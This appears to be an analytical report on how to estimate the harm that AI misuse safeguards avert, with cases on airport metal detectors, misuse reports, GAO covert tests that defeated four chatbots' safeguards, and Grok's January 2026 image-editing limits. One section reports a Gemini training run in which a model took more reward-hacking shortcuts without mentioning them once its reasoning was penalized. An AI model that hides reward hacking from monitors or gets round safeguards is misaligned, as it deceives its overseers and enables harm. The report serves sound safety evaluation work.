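The first bracket is the filter's effect if attackers carry on as before, and the second is the change caused by their response to it. Suppose annual harm is $20 million without a filter, and would be $10 million with one if nobody changed methods. If attackers learn to evade the filter and harm rises to $15 million, the filter averts $5 million instead of $10 million. If half of them give up instead, harm falls to $5 million and the filter averts $15 million. A developer that tests a filter on last quarter's prompts estimates only the first bracket, so its estimate of the total harm averted can be too high or too low.

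### Why old estimates fail under new policies

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described this problem in the models that governments used to compare economic policies. Economists estimated how households and firms had behaved, then assumed this behavior would continue under a new policy. Lucas objected that a new policy changes people's expectations, and therefore their decisions.

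Lucas gives the example of household spending. Suppose households spend 90% of what they regard as their permanent income, and that half of the past variation in income was temporary. In the data, spending will then rise by 45 cents for each extra dollar of income, because households save most of what they expect to lose again. If the government raises incomes permanently and households know it, they will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar. The estimate of 45 cents, though correct for the old pattern of income, will then be half the true figure.

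Trials of safeguards can mislead in the same way. Suppose an attacker would need 20 hours to find a way around a filter, and doing so would save two hours of work a week. During a four-week trial, a bypass would save only eight hours, so the attacker doesn't look for one and the filter appears to work perfectly. If the filter is permanent, a bypass would save as much time as it took to find after ten weeks, and more after that. The trial measured the response to a temporary filter, which differs from the response to a permanent one.

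Lucas accepted that the economic models of the day made good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them for recent errors. But he argued that this accuracy was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, an analyst who updates a model of misuse every week might predict next week's blocked requests well and still be unable to predict what would happen if the developer removed the filter.

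The objection matters less when people adapt slowly, which Lucas expected in most cases. If attackers need a year to adjust, last quarter's estimate may still be good enough for a decision about next month.

### Metal detectors and the attacks that followed

The best-known evidence of this kind of response comes from airport security. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four counterterrorism measures that governments took between 1973 and 1986 and judged metal detectors the most successful.

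Three years later, two of them examined what else had changed, using quarterly counts of several types of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988 (Enders and Sandler, 1993, *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*). They modeled the types together, so that each could depend on the recent history of the others, and tested whether the counts shifted when a policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings.

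In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that terrorist groups have limited resources and economize on them much as businesses do, so when one type of attack requires more resources, they switch to similar ones. The fall in diplomatic incidents shows that a safeguard can also reduce attacks it does not target.

The new attacks may do more damage than the old ones. According to an article by NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of protected facilities may have led to fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people. Suppose detectors prevent 20 hijackings that would have killed one person each, and groups respond with eight more kidnappings and assassinations that kill three people each. There would be 12 fewer incidents but four more deaths.

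CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices, classes airport screening as "Promising" because it significantly reduces hijackings. The rating leaves open whether screening reduces terrorism. According to Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review, metal detectors reduce hijackings but may also displace terrorism to other kinds of attack, and there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The study by Enders and Sandler had no control group, so a change in terrorist groups' aims in the same years could account for some of the shift.

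A developer that filters requests for one kind of cyberattack must also choose which outcome to measure. If it counts only that kind of attack, it will miss any increase in fraud or extortion by the same people on the same assistant. The target effect should cover the methods attackers could plausibly switch to, as well as the open-weight models and other developers' assistants they could use.

### Casual and persistent attackers

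Attackers also differ in how hard they try. Suppose a filter faces 1,000 attempts at misuse, 950 from casual users and 50 from persistent attackers. If it blocks 99% of the casual users' attempts and half of the persistent attackers' attempts, it blocks 96.6% overall. But if only the persistent attackers can do serious harm, the filter prevents half of that harm.

The block rate is also a poor guide to whether the filter is getting better or worse, because it depends mostly on the casual users.

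| Situation | Casual attempts | Share of the 50 persistent attempts blocked | Overall block rate | Serious harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 950 | 50% | 96.6% | 50% |
| Persistent attackers learn | 950 | 25% | 95.3% | 25% |
| Most casual users give up | 190 | 50% | 88.8% | 50% |
| Persistent attackers learn, and publicity attracts casual users | 2,850 | 25% | 97.7% | 25% |

When persistent attackers learn to evade the filter, the harm it prevents halves, but the block rate drops by just over one percentage point. When most casual users give up, the block rate drops by almost eight points even though the filter works as well as before. In the last row, the block rate is higher than at the start, but the filter prevents half as much harm.

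In these figures, every attempt is final, but a persistent attacker can try again. Suppose each of the 50 attempts came from a different person, and each person were willing to try up to five times, with an independent one-half chance of being stopped each time. About 97% of them would get through. The filter would then reduce harm by only about 3%, while the developer would still log about half of all attempts as blocked. Account monitoring can change this result, because each blocked attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the person and ban them.

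Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real search of this kind. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's abilities sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to make the model reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. The block rate for the test requests would have been very high, but almost useless for estimating how well the safeguards worked against the larger campaign.

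A developer could reduce the problem by reporting separate block rates for different kinds of attacker, such as accounts that rephrase a request after a refusal and accounts that do not. The harm averted depends on the block rate for attackers who could do serious damage. But the developer has to identify these attackers first, and the most capable may be the hardest to recognize.

### What misuse reports can support

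Developers' reports on the misuse they find are among the few public sources on real attackers. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biology. The company says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical of misuse.

Even a report on every detected case would underrepresent skilled attackers. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated actors, because skilled ones disguise their purpose. Suppose 900 unskilled and 100 skilled people misuse an assistant, and the developer detects 60% of the unskilled and 10% of the skilled. Its records would then contain 540 unskilled people and 10 skilled ones, so skilled attackers would be less than 2% of recorded misusers despite being 10% of all misusers. An analyst who knew both detection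 rates could correct for this, but the developer usually cannot measure how many skilled attackers it missed.

The people a safeguard deters never appear in the records. A developer would have no misuse to report if its monitoring deterred every would-be attacker, but also if the monitoring detected nothing. A report of 60 banned accounts is consistent with no deterrence or with hundreds of deterred people, who could account for most of what the safeguard prevents.

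The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* says the most encouraging part of Anthropic's report is that the company detected and disrupted the attempts it describes. But a report on disrupted operations would leave out any that succeeded, however many there were. Disruption can also be brief. In one of the biology cases, the operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude returned within days of Anthropic's ban.

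Disrupting an operation also does not necessarily avert harm. Anthropic removed an account behind about 70 fabricated news sites and says it did so before the network could build a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible engagement. With more time, it might have found an audience, or its articles might have continued to attract few readers. Anthropic cannot directly observe much of what happens to an influence operation's content after it leaves the platform.

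In the cases it reports, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models except for one case of a lab copying the model's abilities. We would expect this if the models' stronger safeguards work, and Anthropic describes how its classifiers limited a biology researcher to weaker models. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the nine months covered, and the report would also miss attackers who had learned to hide from the model's safeguards. The finding is some evidence that the safeguards divert misuse, but we cannot use it to estimate how much.

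Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, choosing those with enough detail to classify. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

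For every 100 low-risk accounts, the sample contained about 50 higher-risk ones in the first half and 128 in the second. If Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones, that alone would explain the whole rise. Guru and colleagues also found that more accounts were used to ask for help with operations inside networks the users had already entered, which makes a real change in attackers' behavior more plausible. But this evidence comes from the same selected accounts, so it could also reflect changes in detection.

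Misuse reports are more useful for showing that something happens than for measuring how often. One documented case is enough to prove that people route refused requests to a more permissive model, or that a banned operator can return within days. Searching a fixed period comes closer to measuring a rate. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That count leaves out researchers whose affiliation Anthropic could not detect.

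### Covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

Covert tests avoid part of the selection problem because the testers know about every attempt, including those a platform misses. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the testers triggered safeguards on all four platforms and got past them each time. They obtained a usable attack plan from every platform in less than 12 hours, though GAO notes the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

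This is good evidence that a determined person could defeat the safeguards in place that spring, but weaker evidence of how often such people would succeed. If similar attempts succeeded only 47% of the time, four successes in four tests would still happen about one time in 20. The companies have also kept changing their safeguards since the tests.

GAO's summary does not describe a comparison with people who planned the same attacks without AI, or with people who used AI without safeguards. The invented figures below show why both comparisons matter. In each row, a tester using an AI assistant with safeguards needs 12 hours.

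| Hours needed without AI | Hours needed with unguarded AI | Time AI still saves despite safeguards | Delay that safeguards cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 28 hours | 10 hours |
| 40 | 11 | 28 hours | 1 hour |
| 12 | 2 | None | 10 hours |
| 12 | 11 | None | 1 hour |

The test results would be the same in all four cases. In the third row, the safeguards remove the whole advantage AI would have given the attacker, even though the tester defeated them. In the second row, AI saves the attacker more than a day and the safeguards hardly interfere. GAO checked that the plans were viable, but the tester might have been able to produce them just as quickly from other sources.

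The tests also leave out deterrence. Government testers do not risk arrest, and an account suspension does them little harm. Real attackers might stop after a warning or never start, so the tests could understate what the safeguards prevent among people who are less determined or have more to lose.

### When a model adapts to a safeguard

Some safeguards target the AI system's own behavior, and training can produce a similar response to them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, without doing the task properly.

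*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, so someone who judged the penalty by reading it would have thought the penalty worked. But over the same run, the share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

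*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts grew at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that caught only the mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a 10% fall while the total rose by 26%. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have recorded a 61% fall.

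The model need not have intended to hide anything. Training strengthens whatever earns a higher score, and a solution that took a shortcut without discussing it could escape the penalty. This differs from a criminal looking for a bypass, but an analyst faces the same problem because the safeguard changes how often the harmful behavior is visible.

Google had a comparison, which analysts of human misuse usually lack. In a similar run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The effect was seen in a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and its size may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

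### Measuring delay

Adapting takes attackers time, skill and money, so a safeguard that they eventually defeat may still have prevented harm. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes defensive measures as attempts to raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. On this view, analysts should not judge a safeguard only by whether someone can get past it. They can also measure how long it delays attackers.

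The simplest way to measure the delay a safeguard causes is to time testers on a harmless task that requires similar skills. Suppose ten testers use an unguarded model and all finish, after six hours on average. Another ten use the guarded model for up to 40 hours, and six finish, after 15 hours on average. If the analyst drops the four who ran out of time, the delay appears to be nine hours. Counting them at 40 hours raises the average to 25 hours and the delay to 19, and even this is a minimum, because they might have needed much longer. Analysts should also report results separately for novices and experts, since a safeguard that delays an expert by an hour may stop a novice completely.

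Records of real attackers can supply a second measure, the time between an operator's ban and return. Developers record a return only when they detect it, so the recorded gap is at least as long as the true one. An operator who never reappears in the records may have quit or become better at hiding.

The harm a delay prevents depends on what happens in the meantime. The attacker may give up, as in the model by Clymer and colleagues, or defenders may fix the weakness the attacker needs. Suppose companies take 28 days on average to fix a certain type of software flaw, and an unfixed flaw is equally likely to be fixed on any given day. A delay of d days then multiplies the chance that the flaw is still open by e^(−d/28). A three-week delay cuts the attacker's chance of success by 53%, a one-week delay by 22%, and a 12-hour delay by less than 2%. If the target has no flaw that anyone will fix,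 and the attacker is patient, a delay only postpones the harm.

Delays also shorten as attackers share what they learn. The first person to defeat a filter may need weeks, but if they publish the method, others can use it in minutes. Tests in which each tester starts from nothing will therefore overstate the delay for later attackers, at least until the developer blocks the published method.

Over a long period, a safeguard's effect depends on how quickly attackers find bypasses and how quickly the developer blocks them. Suppose attackers take 20 days on average to find a new bypass after each fix, and the developer takes 10 days to notice and block it. The safeguard then holds for about 20 days out of every 30, or two-thirds of the time. A test on a single day would show only whether the safeguard worked that day, so measuring the average would take repeated audits.

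AI may be shifting this balance toward attackers. Anthropic describes an espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they couldn't. Anthropic argues that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. If similar tools cut the search for a bypass from 20 days to five, the safeguard in the example would hold only a third of the time. To restore the original two-thirds, the developer would have to find and block each bypass within two and a half days.

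## A worked case: the January 2026 limits on Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from X's owner xAI, to alter photos of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Most of the people in the photos were women, and some were children. Grok has a public account on X, so a user could reply to someone's photo with a request and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Fortune (2026) reported that some victims felt violated and that many said X did not answer their reports.

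X restricted Grok's image editing twice in January 2026, and far fewer sexualized images of real people appeared on the site afterward. The effect of these limits is easier to check than that of most safeguards because the harm was frequent and public, so analysts had millions of images to count. But it is still hard to tell how many images the limits prevented, because they applied to nearly everyone at once, leaving few unrestricted users for comparison. Users could also move to other tools, and some found new ways to phrase their requests.

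The claim could refer to two target effects. One is the change in the number of sexualized images of real people that Grok's account posted on X each week, compared with a world in which X set no limits. The other is the change in the total number, which also includes images that people made in private or with other tools. The limits could have greatly reduced the public count while hardly changing the total.

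### The surge and the two limits

On December 31, Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. From December 31 to January 8 it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. Both figures include images that were not sexualized.

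On January 8, or January 9 in some reports, X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying subscribers. The paywall blocked free users' requests only in public replies (TechSpot, 2026). Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in its app.

On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that X also said it was blocking users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. The block applied to both the public account and the private Grok tab inside X. Neither limit covered Grok's separate app or website.

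### Why the measurements disagree

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used an AI model to classify 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. Conger and colleagues ran two models on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 images and classed 12,995 as sexualized.

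Two measurements cover the period after the paywall. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives a share for mid-January. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers conversations from February and March in which Grok generated an image.

| Measurement | Period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
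| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | Images of people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

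Much of the gap between the three early figures comes from differences in definition. Bouchaud found that 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire appeared in 43% of all images. That is close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found when they counted only women. CCDH used a broader definition, which included people in sexual positions as well as people in revealing clothing. Chance explains almost none of the gap, because the sampling error for a random sample of 20,000 images is less than one percentage point either way.

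The definitions also explain most of the difference between the two published totals of 1.8 million and 3 million sexualized images. CCDH reached the higher total by applying its 65% share to 4.6 million images over 11 days. The same share of the 4.4 million images that Conger and colleagues counted would be about 2.9 million.

Other counts are harder to reconcile. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour in a 24-hour analysis in early January. According to another TechSpot (2026) report, Oh put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%. These figures imply about 7,900 images an hour in total, but the 4.4 million images in nine days average about 20,400 an hour. An analyst who took the count before the limits from one source and the count after them from another could find a large change caused only by the difference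 in methods.

CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and from these estimated a total of about 23,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that there were at least 23,000, but the figure is an estimate that could be too high or too low. Sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages from pictures add further uncertainty.

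None of the three early shares shows how many images depicted real people without their consent. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok, the person calling on it was not the author of the original post. This suggests that most edits were of other people's photos, although the replies include ordinary questions as well as image requests.

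Fontana and colleagues come closer to measuring the harm the claim describes. An AI model flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the total. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Without those, the share is 2.94%. Another 1,436 conversations had images that could no longer be retrieved, perhaps because X or the users had removed them. If all of those had met the definition, the share would rise from 2.94% to 5.8%.

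The 53% and 3% figures use different definitions, so they don't show that the share fell from 53% to 3%. The 53% includes pictures of people who asked to appear in swimwear, while the 3% covers only conversations in which a user explicitly requested an intimate image. If only a fifth of the December images in minimal attire had met the narrower definition, the comparable December share would be about 11%, and the fall would be 3.5-fold instead of 17-fold. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the limits and say they cannot determine whether the problem grew or shrank.

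### What happened before the ban

The two AI Forensics figures are the best before-and-after comparison because both measure how often people appear in minimal attire. The share fell from about half to under 10% by January 13 to 14, but X announced the ban only on January 14, so at least part of the fall came before the announcement.

X may have begun filtering requests earlier. Its statement described the technical measures as already in place, and AI Forensics interprets the fall as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. On January 9, NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash* reported that the public account seemed to have largely stopped making sexualized images of identifiable people. But WIRED's *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem* found the account still making such images for paying users that morning. An analyst would need to know when the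 filters took effect to credit the fall to the ban.

The paywall could also explain the fall in the share, even without any filter. AI Forensics found that verified users, who have paid accounts, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterward. Let q be the sexualized share of verified users' images in December and r the share for everyone else. Then

0.53 = 0.22q + 0.78r.

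If q was 10%, r was about 65%. Removing the free users would then have cut the overall share from 53% to 10%, even if the remaining users behaved the same way. If q was 53%, the paywall would have left the share unchanged, and something else must have caused the fall. Bouchaud told WIRED on January 9 that the prompts and results were the same kind as before, but fewer, which suggests q was not very low. The December share for verified users alone would show how much of the fall the paywall could have caused.

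The number of sexualized images depends on Grok's total output as well as the sexualized share. During the surge, Grok posted about 3.4 million images a week, and 53% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized. If verified users had continued at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have cut the weekly total to about 750,000. About 400,000 of those would have been sexualized if the share had stayed at 53%, or 75,000 if it had fallen to 10%. Some free users may have subscribed, though, since Grok's refusals included a link to do so.

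### Fading novelty and public outcry

A joke that spreads in a few days can lose its appeal just as quickly, so the images might have become less common even without the limits. In a before-and-after comparison, any such decline would look like an effect of the limits.

The paywall, possibly together with unannounced filters, probably caused most of the first drop in public images. The timing suggests that fading novelty was not the main cause. Oh also downloaded Grok's image replies for one hour each day, and NBC News reports that the number of sexualized images among them rose from 6,659 on Monday, January 5, to 7,751 on Wednesday, January 7. By Friday morning, after the paywall had started, both NBC News and WIRED saw far fewer. One hour a day is a small sample, but it would be a considerable coincidence if interest had suddenly faded just as the paywall started.

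That argument weakens with time, because interest might have faded by March even without the limits. Subtracting the March count from the January peak therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of the limits' effect that month.

Public outcry is a common shock that is even harder to separate from the limits, because it helped bring them about and might also have discouraged users directly. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and Musk warned the next day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Oh's counts kept rising for several days after that, though these events may have slowed the increase. News coverage could also have introduced the feature to people who had never heard of it.

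To estimate how many images X's limits prevented, an analyst has to specify what would have happened to the outcry without them. If it had continued, more governments might have blocked Grok, which would have reduced the number of images even without X's limits. If the outcry had never happened, X might not have acted. The most useful comparison for judging X's decision keeps the outcry and removes only X's limits, but the analyst then has to predict what governments would have done.

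Users also changed what they asked for. Conger and colleagues found that after the ban Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still made images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* described users who submitted a photo of a woman and a drawing of a stick figure and asked Grok to put her in the figure's pose. Such an image can be sexualized without showing anyone in minimal attire, so a count based on clothing would miss it.

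Only 5.2% of the confirmed conversations in Fontana and colleagues' data involved a request to replace clothing with swimwear, so an analyst who kept searching for the bikini requests common in early January would have missed most of the later cases. Some of the remaining users were very persistent. Nine of the 839 users behind the confirmed conversations accounted for about a fifth of the cases.

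### Countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later. The paywall was already in force everywhere by then, so comparing either country with one that kept Grok would estimate the effect of losing the chatbot altogether, on top of the paywall, rather than the effect of the paywall itself.

The blocks were also brief. Malaysia restored access before the end of January, and Reuters reports that the Philippines lifted its block as well. X announced the ban only a few days after the first blocks. The published image counts do not separate requests by country. A count of Indonesian requests would not measure the harm to people in Indonesia anyway, because someone abroad could alter a photo of a woman there.

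The geoblock that X announced on January 14 is more promising. The ban on the public account applied worldwide, but the Grok tab inside X had to refuse these images only where they were illegal. Countries where the images were legal could serve as controls for the tab, because they had the same surge and much of the same publicity.

This comparison would still have problems. X did not specify which countries were affected. The laws may also deter people, and Britain had made it a crime to create such images, so a lower British count could not be attributed to the geoblock alone. The block also did not always work. TechSpot cites tests by The Verge in which testers with free accounts in Britain could still make the images, often after rewording their requests. Most importantly, images made in the tab are private, so X would have to supply the counts.

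### The app and the website

People who lost access to the public account when the paywall started could easily have switched to Grok's app, its website or the tab inside X. NBC News found on January 9 that all three still edited images to put people in revealing clothing, without requiring a paid account.

After X announced the ban, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves and each other. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok made sexualized images in 45 of 55 cases in mid-January and in 29 of 43 in late January, even though many prompts said the person had not consented. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. People who wanted to keep using a major chatbot for such images were therefore more likely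 to move to another part of Grok than to a competitor.

There is little evidence of how many did. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 Grok conversations after the ban and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. People were therefore using Grok for sexual images outside X's public threads, but without a matching figure from before the limits, we can't tell whether that use increased. X's own risk assessments do not help, since Vergnolle found that none of the company's three annual reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok as a risk.

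Web traffic is weak evidence about displacement, because the figures are compatible with none or with a great deal of it. AIGazine (2026) cites estimates that visits to Grok's website rose from 271 million in December to 314 million in January. Most of those visits probably had nothing to do with undressing anyone, and publicity might have attracted more people for other reasons. But if one in 20 of the 43 million additional visits had produced a sexualized edit, the total would be more than two million images.

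Some of the missing demand could also have gone to specialized "nudify" sites without leaving a public record. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that generate nudified images of real people from uploaded photos, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month.

Displacement to sites where users post the images would be easier to see. According to Fortune, Oh's count for the five other leading sites for sexualized deepfakes was 79 images an hour, or about 13,000 a week. If 1% of 1.8 million images a week had moved to those sites, their output would have more than doubled. With Grok, the loss on X is visible but any gain elsewhere is mostly hidden. Researchers who studied deepfake forums after MrDeepFakes closed had the opposite problem, because they could count activity on sites that may have gained users but not on the site that lost them.

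A private image may also do a different amount of harm than a public one. It does not automatically appear under the victim's own post, but the person who made it can share it elsewhere. AI Forensics describes some images from Grok's separate image tool as vastly more explicit than those on X. Counting images alone could therefore understate or overstate the reduction in harm, as it could when attempts move to a weaker or stronger model.

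### Bounds on the net reduction

Suppose the limits removed D sexualized images a week from X, and a share d of them reappeared elsewhere. The net reduction is

D(1 − d).

D is the gap between what Grok would have posted without the limits and what it did post. If V₀ and V₁ are the total numbers of images a week without and with the limits, and p₀ and p₁ are the sexualized shares, then

D = V₀p₀ − V₁p₁.

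Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they do not state a weekly total for mid-January. V₁ is therefore unknown. We can still calculate bounds on D for that period from four assumptions:

- Without the limits, Grok would have posted at least as many images a week as before December 31, about 242,000, and no more than during the surge, about 3.4 million.
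- Between 41% and 65% of those images would have been sexualized.
- The limits did not increase the total number of images on X.
- With the limits, no more than 10% of the images were sexualized.

The upper bound on D is 65% of 3.4 million, or about 2.2 million images a week, which assumes that the limits stopped every sexualized image. The lower bound is about 75,000 images a week, which assumes that the limits cut the sexualized share from 41% to 10% but left the weekly total unchanged at 242,000.

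The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly interest would have faded. The assumptions could also be wrong. Oh's counts were rising, so the surge might have grown further, which would raise the upper bound. If the outcry would have reduced the sexualized share without action by X, the lower bound is too high and could be zero.

A count of the images Grok posted after January 8 would help somewhat. Suppose the count was still 750,000 a week, as it would have been if verified users had carried on as before. Since the limits did not increase the total, Grok would have posted at least that many without them, and the lower bound on D would rise to about 230,000.

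For the net reduction, displacement matters as well:

| Share that reappeared elsewhere (d) | Net weekly reduction if D is 75,000 | Net weekly reduction if D is 2.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 2.2 million |
| 20% | 60,000 | 1.8 million |
| 80% | 15,000 | 440,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If d can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the net reduction is between zero and 2.2 million images a week. It could be negative if people who moved to the app made more images there than they had on X. The evidence supports the claim that the limits reduced sexualized images in public threads on X, but it does not establish that they reduced the total number people made.

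Weekly counts of sexualized edits of real people on Grok's app, website and private tab, before and after January 8, would narrow this range more than any other missing figure. If no more than 20% of the images had reappeared there, and few people had moved to nudify sites, the net reduction would be between 60,000 and 2.2 million a week. If at least 80% had reappeared, the reduction would be at most 440,000 a week. A better count of public images could not raise the lower bound above zero, because d might still be 100%.

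Narrowing D would require a separate measure of demand. After the paywall started, Grok answered free users' image requests with a public message about subscribing. The weekly number of those messages would roughly show how quickly demand was fading, although it would also fall as people heard about the paywall and stopped asking.

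## Experiments and registered forecasts that would supply a comparison

Nobody can now find out how many sexualized images Grok would have posted in January 2026 without X's limits. X could have created a comparison at the time, for example by starting the paywall a week later in some randomly chosen countries. Researchers can randomly choose which volunteers use a safeguarded model. Forecasters can record what they expect with and without a safeguard before anyone decides whether to adopt it.

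### What randomization can recover

Random assignment provides the missing control group, but only for outcomes that an experiment can ethically produce. Of the steps between a blocked request and averted harm, the most suitable one to test is whether people fail at the task they wanted help with. Researchers can give volunteers harmless tasks that require the same skills as an attack. They cannot randomize who wants to carry out an attack, or let one go ahead to measure the damage.

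In the earlier filter example, a trial could measure the fall in completed tasks from 100 to 81, but only if its participants had the same skills and alternatives as the people who misuse AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists. Researchers instead have to assume which characteristics matter, such as education or experience with AI, and recruit people who share them.

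### Two uplift trials with different results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The results gave no evidence that AI raised the completion rate (p = 0.759).

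AI seemed to help with individual steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a model fitted afterward to all the tasks together, the estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

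In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study was only partly randomized, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order.

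Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two studies. In the laboratory study, the 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a 3.5-fold increase. Better models don't explain the gap either, since both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The tasks probably explain most of the difference between the two studies' results. Participants in the computer study only had to give correct answers, while those in the laboratory also had to keep cells alive and choose the right materials from a long inventory. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences in the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. In the computer study, AI gave no advantage on a virology task for which all participants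 had received the key scientific paper. This suggests that part of AI's usual advantage came from helping participants find information, although a missing section of the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result less reliable.

Neither study measured the effect of a safeguard. Hong and colleagues turned safety classifiers off for everyone in the AI group. Zhang and colleagues used models that sometimes refused, but had no comparison group using the same models without safeguards. Accuracy in that group might have been 17%, which would mean the safeguards prevented nothing, or 30%, which would mean they prevented a lot.

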